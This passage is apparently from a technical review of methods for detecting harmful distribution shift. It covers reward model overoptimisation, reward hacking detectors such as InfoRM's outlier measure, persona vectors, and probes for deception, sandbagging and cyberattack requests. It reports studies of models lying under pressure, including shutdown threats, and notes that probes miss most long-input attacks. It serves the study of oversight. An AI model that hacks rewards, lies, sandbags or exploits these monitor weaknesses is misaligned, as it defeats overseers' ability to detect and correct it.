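Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a rise in error instead of a shift. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and labels some of the new items as they arrive. The test raises an alarm once a lower confidence limit for the new error rate exceeds an upper limit for the old rate by more than the tolerance. They construct the limits so that the developer can check after every new label without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines a harmful shift as one that reduces performance.

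If new labels are unavailable, another option is to reproduce the shift in data that already has labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that use tabular data. It separates changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because either can cause the same shift in the inputs. Similarly, a developer whose language model has started to write longer responses could check the reward model on the longest labelled responses, but this would miss any other change that came with the extra length.

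Some recent results show a closer link between distance and errors. *TabMF* (2026) introduces a network that represents a whole table as a vector. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the vectors for the original and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published loss of accuracy. This is strong evidence that distance can indicate lost accuracy, although with only nine tasks the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7 to 0.99.

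A correlation between distance and loss across tasks is easier to achieve than a forecast of loss within one task. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting, makes this point about earlier work that found a correlation above 0.60 across datasets. That correlation doesn't establish that distance can rank the shifts a single deployed model encounters. Someone training a language model has one reward model and a series of batches from successive versions of the policy, so they need to rank shifts within a single deployment.

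### Disagreement between models

Another way to detect harm without labels is to check whether several plausible heads start to disagree. If many heads fit the labelled set about equally well but give different answers on new items, they can't all be right. Because this check compares only the heads' answers, it doesn't detect a shift that changes none of them.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a method of this kind called D3M. It has three stages:

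1. Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over possible scores for each item, instead of a single set of scores.
2. Draw many sets of predictions from this distribution for a random batch of held-out items, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's average prediction. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Do the same for a batch of new items, and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, for example, 90% of those from the held-out batches.

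Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and tissue slides from different hospitals. With only 50 new items per batch, the methods detected the shifts at these rates:

| Method | Heart disease | New CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
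| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Classifier that tells the sets apart | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

All tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, so detection rates of 4% and 5% are no better than chance. The classifiers are less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images, but these look so much like the old ones that 50 are too few for a distance test to tell the two sets apart. Using more images would make the distance tests more likely to detect this difference, but also more likely to flag harmless ones.

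A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, so the shifts in the data were harmless. D3M had a low false-alarm rate over this period compared with the other methods. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and all the methods raised alarms.

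D3M's results on small batches are noisy. The heart-disease rate of 69% has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Detectron did better there, but it needs the original training data and further training whenever it checks a batch. D3M's disagreement measure can also miss errors, because its sampled predictions differ only in the last layer. If the representation gives sound and faulty proofs the same vector, the heads may all agree on a wrong answer.

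Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, take an answer written by one language model and measure how improbable it is under a second model, or how uncertain the second model's predictions are as it processes the answer. They aim to catch errors that the first model makes with high confidence, which measures of its own confidence miss. The difference of confidences has the same serious gap, since a reward model may rate a hacked response as the better one with very high confidence. A second model helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

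### Sparser representations on harder tasks

The shape of a single vector may also indicate unfamiliar input, with no labelled set for comparison. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that the last-layer vectors of language models become sparser as tasks get harder, meaning that fewer coordinates hold most of the vector's squared length. Their main measure is the share held by the largest k% of coordinates:

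(sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of hᵢ² over all coordinates).

In a Qwen model, the correlation between sparsity and difficulty was above 0.89 across the five difficulty levels of a set of 500 maths problems. Sparsity also rose when Jin and colleagues added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, gave the model a context that contradicted what it had learned, or made the context longer.

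The relation is much weaker for single items. On 10,000 maths problems with finer difficulty scores, every correlation had a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with so many problems, a correlation of about 0.22 is enough to produce a p-value that low. The differences can also be tiny. In a transformer that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial facts, accuracy was 81% on memorised facts and 38% on the hardest ones, while the share held by the largest 10% of coordinates rose only from 45.7% to 46.2%. Smaller transformers showed no clear trend.

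Sparsity is also a poor way to compare versions of a model that is still training, because an untrained version and a much more accurate one can be almost equally sparse. In the same artificial setting, the largest 5% of coordinates held a share of about 0.275 at the start, when accuracy was near 10%. That share rose to about 0.32, then fell to 0.278, by which time accuracy was about 75%.

This problem disappears for a frozen reward model, but others remain. Longer contexts gave sparser vectors, so sparsity might rise only because a policy writes longer responses. The effect is weaker and less consistent in the middle layers, where developers often place probes. Unlike most of the measures so far, sparsity also changes when the vectors rotate. For example, the larger coordinate of (1, 0) holds all of the squared length, but after a 45° rotation each coordinate holds half. Jin and colleagues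 did not test whether sparsity predicts the errors of reward models or monitors, and a text that is hard for a language model to continue may be easy for a monitor to classify.

### Comparing along one chosen direction

If only some directions matter, researchers can choose one in advance and compare texts along it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict how fine-tuning will change a language model's character. A *persona vector* is a direction in representation space that corresponds to a trait, such as flattering the user.

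*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes how to extract a persona vector for a trait. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite. Another model scores the responses, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that clearly follow the prompt. They average the representations over the tokens of each response and subtract the mean for the opposite trait from the mean for the trait.

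The forecast compares each training response y with the response y′ that the model itself writes to the same prompt x. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for this *projection difference*:

v·(a(x, y) − a(x, y′)),

where v is the persona vector and a(x, y) is the representation of response y to prompt x. If the training response has a value of 3 along v and the model's own response has a value of 1, the difference is 2, and training on that response should push the model towards the trait. If both have a value of 3, the difference is 0, because the model already writes that way. Using the same prompt for both responses also prevents a difference in subject matter from looking like a difference in character.

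Kowal and colleagues tested whether such scores identify harmful training data. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or maths solutions with mistakes. They scored the examples with different methods, removed the highest-scoring ones, trained again and had another model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model was. For medical advice and misaligned opinions, the projection difference did better than influence functions, an established method for estimating how each training example changes a model's behaviour. The projection difference was also about eight times faster.

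The score that includes the model's own response was less reliable than influence functions on the maths mistakes, which have little obvious connection to evil. A simpler score, v·a(x, y), leaves out that response and sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the maths data, but it did best on a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on the 5% it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on everything, 67, and an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. So a direction extracted for a trait works best when the harm in the data resembles that trait.

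Forecasts for many traits at once have been less clear. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to predict how fine-tuning changes the relative strength of 265 values, such as playfulness or respect for intellectual property. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were mostly positive, but the overall results were "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall with the model's tendency to refuse requests, so a method that detects only a change in refusals could appear to predict dozens of values. The study also does not interpret single projections, because a value's vector may contain a generic component that many datasets share, and instead compares only the ranking of values within a dataset.

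On a dataset of buggy code, projections of the model's representations correlated moderately with the actual changes in values, but vectors from a separate text encoder did not predict them. The encoder's vectors represent the data only as ordinary programming questions. This result supports comparing texts using the representations of the model that will be trained on them.

A chosen direction can stay useful while the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from early versions of OLMo-3, an open language model, after as little as 0.22% of its initial training. Adding these vectors to the representations of the finished chat model still made it express the traits, although the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of initial training. However, a threshold set on an early version could still be wrong for a later one if the typical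 projection onto v has changed.

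## Evidence from reward models

Researchers who train a language model against a reward model usually track how far it has drifted without using representations. They compare the probabilities that the current policy π and the starting policy π₁ give to the same responses. The usual summary is the KL divergence,

KL = E[log π(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)],

where the average runs over prompts s and over responses a that the current policy writes. At a KL of 20, the geometric mean of the probability ratio is e²⁰, so a typical response is about 485 million times more probable than it was at the start. Language models compute these probabilities exactly, so a modest sample of responses gives a good estimate. Changing the coordinates of the vectors has no effect on it.

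### Overoptimisation and KL

Researchers studying overoptimisation need to know the true quality of responses throughout training, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) therefore used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They labelled pairs of responses with the gold model, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and trained a policy against the smaller model. They then used the gold model to score the policy's responses at every stage of training.

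Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest, the gain was about d(α − βd). For reinforcement learning, it was about d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The constants were fitted to models from 2022, but researchers still use the set-up.

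"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9, and reinforcement learning can go far beyond that without optimising the reward any harder.

The KL between a policy and its starting policy can be a poor guide to how often the reward model makes errors. If the policy learns to open every response with a polite phrase that the starting policy used once in a million responses, and nothing else changes, the KL is 13.8, but the reward model may rank the responses as well as before. If the policy instead learns a trick that the reward model scores too highly, and uses it in 1% of responses, up from one in a million, the KL is only 0.08, although the trick has become 10,000 times more common.

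KL also ignores how much the reward model has learned. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, attribute overoptimisation to the shift in responses together with uncertainty about what people prefer among responses that the labelled data cover poorly. They prove that a policy trained with their method falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most about

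C² √(M/N),

up to constants and logarithms. Here N is the number of labelled comparisons, M measures the complexity of the family of reward models, and C measures how poorly the labelled data cover the comparison policy's responses. If C doubles, restoring the same guarantee takes 16 times as many comparisons.

The paper's example has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label that prefers the first to the second. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In this example, its loss is lowest when the policy never gives the second response, however it divides its probability between the other two. A policy that gives the first and third responses equally often therefore fits the label perfectly, even though the third is the worst. The paper's remedy is to add a second training term that makes the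 policy imitate good responses, such as the preferred ones in the data.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

The most direct evidence that reward models get worse on unfamiliar text comes from changing prompts and responses separately. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took English texts with pairs of summaries and machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They then checked whether an open reward model still preferred the summary in each pair that people had preferred.

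They also measured calibration error. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence, which here is the probability given to the higher-scoring response, and then computed the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
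| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. Some of the loss may come from the translation itself, which can blur a difference between two summaries that was clear in English. But the smaller drop for prompts is plausible, because both responses in a pair share the prompt, so much of its effect on their scores may cancel.

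LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. As they changed more words in the responses, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text. It is unclear whether the original preference still applies to text that garbled. The overconfidence after small changes matters more in practice, because a policy that has drifted moderately still writes fluent text. A developer who relies on a drop in confidence to detect the problem may notice it late.

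LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the shift from the scores alone, using the *energy score*,

−log(exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses. With translated responses, it reached an AUROC of 0.73, and with translated prompts 0.63. A threshold that classified 95% of one kind of pair correctly misclassified about 71% of the other kind in both cases.

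One likely reason for this weak result is that training fixes only the difference between two scores, while the energy score also depends on their level. For example, scores of 4 and 2 imply the same confidence as scores of 7 and 5, but the energy scores are −4.13 and −7.13. Because training doesn't fix the level, the typical level can vary from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity.

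Responses can also be unfamiliar to the reward model from the first update if the labelled pairs came from other models. KL from the starting policy is still zero at that point, so it cannot detect a mismatch that was already there. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports the related finding that reward models with high benchmark scores gave worse results in reinforcement learning when they were built from a different base model than the policy.

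### A reward model with a narrow representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) reports the most extensive evidence that distances in representation space can reveal reward hacking. Its reward model, InfoRM, has an *information bottleneck*, a narrow layer trained to keep only information that helps predict preferences.

The bottleneck has 128 or 256 coordinates. For each one, the network computes a mean m and a standard deviation t from the text, and then draws a value m + tε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. A small network turns the resulting vector into a score. Training minimises

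−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + β · (K(preferred) + K(rejected)),

where K is the KL divergence between a text's distribution in the bottleneck and a standard Gaussian:

K = ½ Σ (m² + t² − 1 − ln t²).

A coordinate with m = 0 and t = 1 for every text carries no information and adds nothing to the loss. One with m = 2 and t = 0.5 adds 2.3 to K, which adds 0.23 to the loss at the preferred β of 0.1. The penalty therefore favors dropping any feature that doesn't improve the network's predictions enough to offset it. It also constrains the origin and scale of the space, which ordinary reward-model training does not.

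Miao and colleagues built a version of InfoRM from each of four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), using Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out comparisons from the same data, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model. On RewardBench, which uses different data, it was more accurate than the standard model by 3.8 percentage points with Llama2-7B and 1.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

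They measure shift with the *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP), which takes four steps:

1. Run responses from the starting policy and from the current policy through InfoRM, and record the bottleneck vectors.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the starting policy's vectors, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of each current response from that mean.
3. Convert each squared distance to a p-value, using the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coordinates.
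4. Report the share of current responses with a p-value below, for example, 0.01.

With 128 coordinates, a response counts as an outlier when its squared distance exceeds about 168. If the starting policy's vectors are Gaussian, about 1% of its own responses should be outliers.

During reinforcement learning against a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues also had GPT-4 label individual responses as hacked or normal. Across all four models and fifteen datasets, hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones in their plots.

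The comparison of measures used one model and one dataset, Llama2-7B on the AlpacaFarm instructions. Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses from the rest. Euclidean distances overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for every kind of response. This would be expected if the hacked responses, like batch B, had moved along directions in which the starting policy's responses vary little. The bottleneck vectors must also have varied much more in some directions than in others, although the penalty pulls them towards a standard Gaussian, for which Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances are equal.

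### Why uncertainty grows with Mahalanobis distance

Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using this distance. Suppose that a reward model has a linear head with fitted weights ŵ, and that the labelled data are compatible with any weights w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ B.

For a vector h, measured from the labelled mean, the lowest score that any of these heads gives is

ŵᵀh − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h).

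The last factor is the Mahalanobis distance. In the two-batch example, the lowest plausible score is √B below the fitted score at batch A's mean and 5√B below it at batch B's. The labelled texts barely vary along the second axis, so the weight on that axis is poorly constrained by their labels. Subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward therefore amounts to training on the lowest plausible score. Miao and colleagues add such a penalty to training and call it IBL.

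The distance describes how wrong some plausible head could be, but the actual head may be fine. The argument also strictly requires the covariance of the *differences* between the two responses in each labelled pair. Miao and colleagues instead use the covariance of the starting policy's responses, assuming that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from that policy. But two responses to the same prompt share its subject, so their vectors are unlikely to be independent. The labelled pairs in the experiments also came from Anthropic's datasets, not from the four starting policies. InfoRM's head is also a small neural network rather than a linear head.

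### How far to trust the outlier measure

The hacking labels cover only crude failures. GPT-4 was instructed to mark a response as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution or strayed far from the question. For example, one hacked answer about cactus soil goes on to explain how to move a succulent outdoors. A fluent answer that flatters the user or hides a mistake would count as normal. The plots therefore show that Mahalanobis distance separates repetitive, evasive and rambling text from normal responses, but simpler checks on length and repetition might also catch such text.

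In two footnotes, Miao and colleagues describe further processing. Before computing distances for the MOP, they apply a "locality-preserving mapping" that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. They also keep only vectors inside a high-probability ellipsoid so that the data look more Gaussian. If this filter removes the starting policy's own most unusual responses, the estimated variances shrink and every distance grows, so the textbook threshold no longer guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate. Even without a filter, if the covariance were estimated from 1,000 Gaussian vectors with 128 coordinates, about 14% of new responses from the starting policy would exceed the threshold. Testing the threshold on held-out, unfiltered responses from the starting policy would give the real rate.

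Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots but don't report what share of hacked responses the MOP detects or what share of normal ones it flags. Without those numbers, nobody can compare the MOP with another detector.

They also conclude that the method works only in InfoRM's space, because many outliers in a standard reward model's space were not hacked. The evidence is a t-SNE plot, which can misplace outliers, without a matching histogram of Mahalanobis distances. The difference might also come partly from the number of dimensions. If responses move by five standard deviations along one direction, a threshold that flags 1% of normal responses would flag about 21% of the shifted ones in 128 Gaussian dimensions, but only about 2% in 4,096, the size of Llama2-7B's vectors. Reducing a standard reward model's vectors to 128 dimensions before measuring distances would test this.

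The best evidence for the MOP is that it helped decide when to stop training. When Miao and colleagues stopped training against a standard reward model once the MOP indicated hacking, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to both a policy trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. InfoRM served as a separate monitor, so training did not reward the policy for fooling it. The test covers one model and two datasets, and it doesn't include the obvious alternative of stopping at a chosen KL.

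The low MOP of policies trained with IBL is much weaker evidence. IBL penalises the same Mahalanobis distance that the MOP is computed from, so the MOP would stay low even if the policy hacked the reward without increasing that distance much. The win rates are better evidence for these policies, although they also came from GPT-4.

### Ensembles and KL penalties

Another way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several and see where they disagree. Such an *ensemble* can combine its members' scores into one reward by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. If three members score a response 3, 3 and 0, the mean is 2, the lowest score is 0, and subtracting the variance (also 2) from the mean gives 0. If all three score a response 2, every rule gives 2. Another method, WARM, averages the members' weights into one network,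 which takes less compute to run but gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward model ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Ensemble members built from the same base model and trained on the same labels are likely to share many errors, which their disagreement can't reveal.

Miao and colleagues trained policies against ensembles and with KL penalties, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with those of a policy trained on InfoRM. These are the results for Llama2-7B, leaving out ties:

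| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: InfoRM wins and losses | Harmlessness prompts: InfoRM wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 58.5% and 13.9% | 63.6% and 7.6% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 64.4% and 9.9% | 34.9% and 28.4% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 44.0% and 17.7% | 49.1% and 16.3% |

On the harmlessness prompts, where hacking was more common, the KL penalty cut InfoRM's lead from 56 percentage points to 6.5. On the helpfulness prompts the lead grew, so keeping the policy close to its starting point seems to have lowered quality. The ensemble narrowed the gap on both sets of prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B on the harmlessness prompts, InfoRM lost to the standard reward model with a KL penalty, 29.7% to 37.8%, but adding IBL reversed that result.

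These comparisons show which training method gave better policies, but not which measurement best predicts a reward model's errors. Testing that would require recording KL, Mahalanobis distance and ensemble disagreement on the same batches, then collecting fresh labels to see how often the reward model was wrong in each batch. Neither Miao and colleagues nor Ackermann and colleagues report such a test.

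### Reweighting the old labels

Density ratios can help to correct a reward model as well as to measure a shift. Because a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is generally not the best one for the current policy's, Ackermann and colleagues retrain it on the old labelled pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by an *importance weight*,

w = π(a|s) π(b|s) / (π₁(a|s) π₁(b|s)),

where a and b are the two responses. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was count for more. In expectation, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new pairs from the current policy, so the method needs no new labels. It also avoids the difficulty of estimating a density ratio with a classifier, because the two policies supply the probabilities. The developer must still have the model that wrote the labelled pairs.

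In a toy problem where the policy picks points in a plane, retraining the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples made it accurate again around the policy's new position. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

Text is harder because the weights become extreme. If each of 100 tokens is e times as probable under the current policy, the ratio for the whole response is e¹⁰⁰, and one such pair would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight and, for typical models, shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight is 100 times higher, keeping the same bound therefore takes 10,000 times as many pairs.

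For language models, they therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into 1.1 and a ratio of e⁻¹⁰⁰ into 0.9. In the main experiments, they also replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the old distribution and 10% of the new one. This keeps the ratio below 10 before they apply the power, so no weight can exceed 1.002. As a result, the reward model trains on almost the same data as before, weighted almost the same way.

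The policies nevertheless improved a lot. On a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, a small open model, summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by the gold model. The new method reached 71.4% with two stages of training and 73.6% with three, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the new method scored 70.4% and PPO 57.0%.

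The method makes two other changes between stages. It measures the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the original one, and it resets part of PPO's internal state. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately, in single runs:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
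| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9 percentage points that the two-stage method gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, since the two-stage results in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The third stage adds more, but the weights may not be the reason, because each stage also trains a new reward model. The new model may have slightly different errors, so tricks that exploited the old one's errors may stop working.

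Win rates show no trend as the importance weights get stronger, although stronger weights should make a visible difference if the weights matter. Without the mixture, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. A ratio of e¹⁰⁰ becomes a weight of 1.1 at the lowest power and 20 at the highest. The experiments lack a control that retrains the reward model at each stage with equal weights. For the language models, Ackermann and colleagues also report only policy quality, not the reward model's accuracy on current responses. The argument that old labels make a reward model suboptimal still holds, but these experiments are weak evidence that importance weighting fixes the problem for text.

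These results show that distance from the original policy is not harmful in itself. Moving the KL reference let the policy drift further from the original, and the gold score rose. Weakening PPO's original KL penalty also raised the score, but didn't match the new method, even at the same KL. Two policies equally far from the original can therefore differ in quality.

### Training the shift away

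DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, is meant to remove the shift from the representations. It needs labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled responses from another, such as the current policy. A second head, called the critic, estimates the *Wasserstein distance* between their representations, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. Like MMD, this distance equals the largest gap between the means of f(X) and f(Y), but over all functions f whose slope never exceeds 1. The critic learns to approximate the f that gives the largest gap. The underlying language model learns to shrink that gap, while the reward head learns the labelled preferences.

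DIAL often helped when the two sources differed in language or style. A reward model trained on English answers to legal questions was 60% accurate on Korean translations. DIAL raised this to 68% using unlabelled Korean text, and training on Korean labels gave 69%. Across three languages and three topics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%.

The evidence for shifts during reinforcement learning comes from a smaller experiment with 227 prompts, some harmful and some that merely sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. After each round of PPO, the researchers sampled one response per prompt and adapted the reward model to those responses. Across three runs, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. But the adapted reward model also received extra training on the labelled pairs, and no control run separates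 the benefit of that training from that of aligning the representations.

The paper offers a bound on the error for the new responses:

new error ≤ old error + (K/2) · W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and K is the steepest slope of the reward. Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it has no term for the case in which no single rule suits both sets. The proof would need the distance between the *labelled* pairs of the two sources, with preferred and rejected responses kept apart, but it uses the distance between unlabelled texts. In the earlier example of a representation that encodes only the length of an answer, the distance and the old error can both be zero, yet the reward model ranks every new pair wrongly.

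The paper acknowledges a practical version of this risk. Suppose the labelled task is to pick out a vegetable among fruits, and the new task is to pick out a fruit among vegetables. The network could align the two sets by giving fruits and vegetables similar representations, while the reward head learns the rule "not fruit", which is wrong for the new task. More varied unlabelled data makes such shortcuts harder to find.

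Aligning the representations also makes the distance between them an unreliable measure of shift. Once training has reduced that distance, a small value shows that the optimisation worked, but the reward may still be wrong. A developer who uses DIAL or IBL would therefore have to measure the shift in a network that took no part in the training, such as a frozen copy of the original language model.

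## Evidence from probes and other monitors

Researchers have often measured how much accuracy a probe loses on new kinds of text, but have rarely checked whether distance in representation space predicts the loss.

Many of these losses involve staged training text. Developers stage lies because genuine examples are scarce and because they can label the responses more easily when they have told the model to lie. Unprompted lies may produce different activations. A probe that learned to detect the instruction to lie would miss them, because their context contains no such instruction. A model told to lie may also represent that it is playing a part, which may differ from how it represents real deception. Staged responses may also share a format or tone that unprompted ones lack.

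### Deception probes and response format

The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo trained logistic regression probes on simple examples from an earlier paper, then tested them in more realistic scenarios where Llama-3.3-70B gave deceptive answers, including insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

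The probe raised far fewer alarms on ordinary responses unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text about deception. It also raised alarms when the model honestly confessed to an earlier lie. Another probe, trained on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie, distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones but not from ordinary ones. Apollo Research compared the probes with each other and with GPT-4o reading the transcripts, but not with a measure of distribution shift.

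Small replications in 2026 passed Apollo Research's released responses through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so the text was off-policy for every model. Probes tested on held-out examples from their own training dataset had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. On the other datasets, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. Reversing their scores would have given 0.73 to 0.84, but a developer would need labels to know to reverse them.

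Response format was one suspect, because the role-play data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is structured multiple choice. A follow-up with Llama-3.2-3B replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer. It trained one probe on vectors averaged over the whole response and another on vectors averaged over the last four tokens:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original responses | AUROC on the fixed sentence |
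|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change to the text helped one probe and hurt the other. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the fixed sentence also removes the reasoning the labels were based on. In exploratory tests, removing only the markup tags made no meaningful difference. The probes may also have used the questions, since a question's source dataset alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.946.

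Bakker and Louizos (2026) better isolated the effect of format in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Their probes read a model's representation just before it answers a multiple-choice question and predict which option is correct. When they shortened the prompt but kept the same questions and correct answers, the average AUROC of standard probes fell by 0.11.

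### Detectors trained on a model's own lies

One explanation for poor transfer is that off-policy lies teach a detector the wrong features. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training detectors on lies the models wrote themselves.

Hopkins and colleagues asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure. In one of the twelve settings, the model plays chess and is told it will be shut down if its rating rises too high. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 checked whether it was a lie, and this check changed about a quarter of the labels. The team then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

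AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

Mismatch with off-policy text therefore can't fully explain poor transfer. It may still contribute, because the study has no matched detector trained on off-policy versions of the same lies. The lies were on-policy but not unprompted, since researchers designed the pressure that produced them. The detectors are also fine-tuned language models, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes on a frozen model.

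Hopkins and colleagues report that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did. A detector trained on false denials of ability in ASCII tasks worked well on chess games in which the model underperformed on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. They judged the similarity by eye and did not measure a distance.

### Long inputs to Gemini

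Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests, and their results show that some probes can lose much more performance than others under distribution shift. They trained the probes on short requests and synthetic multi-turn conversations, both harmful and harmless. The tests also included very long inputs, in which a harmful request appears before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

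| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |

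An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most in the average. Plain averaging dilutes the request. If each of the request's 100 tokens scores 10 points higher, the average over 900,000 tokens rises by only about 0.001.

Both linear probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores afterwards. Any distance between the token vectors of short and long inputs is therefore the same for both, but the first probe misses 99.1% of long attacks and the second misses 1.7%. The second probe's lower miss rate comes with more false alarms. It flags 75% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 8% for the first.

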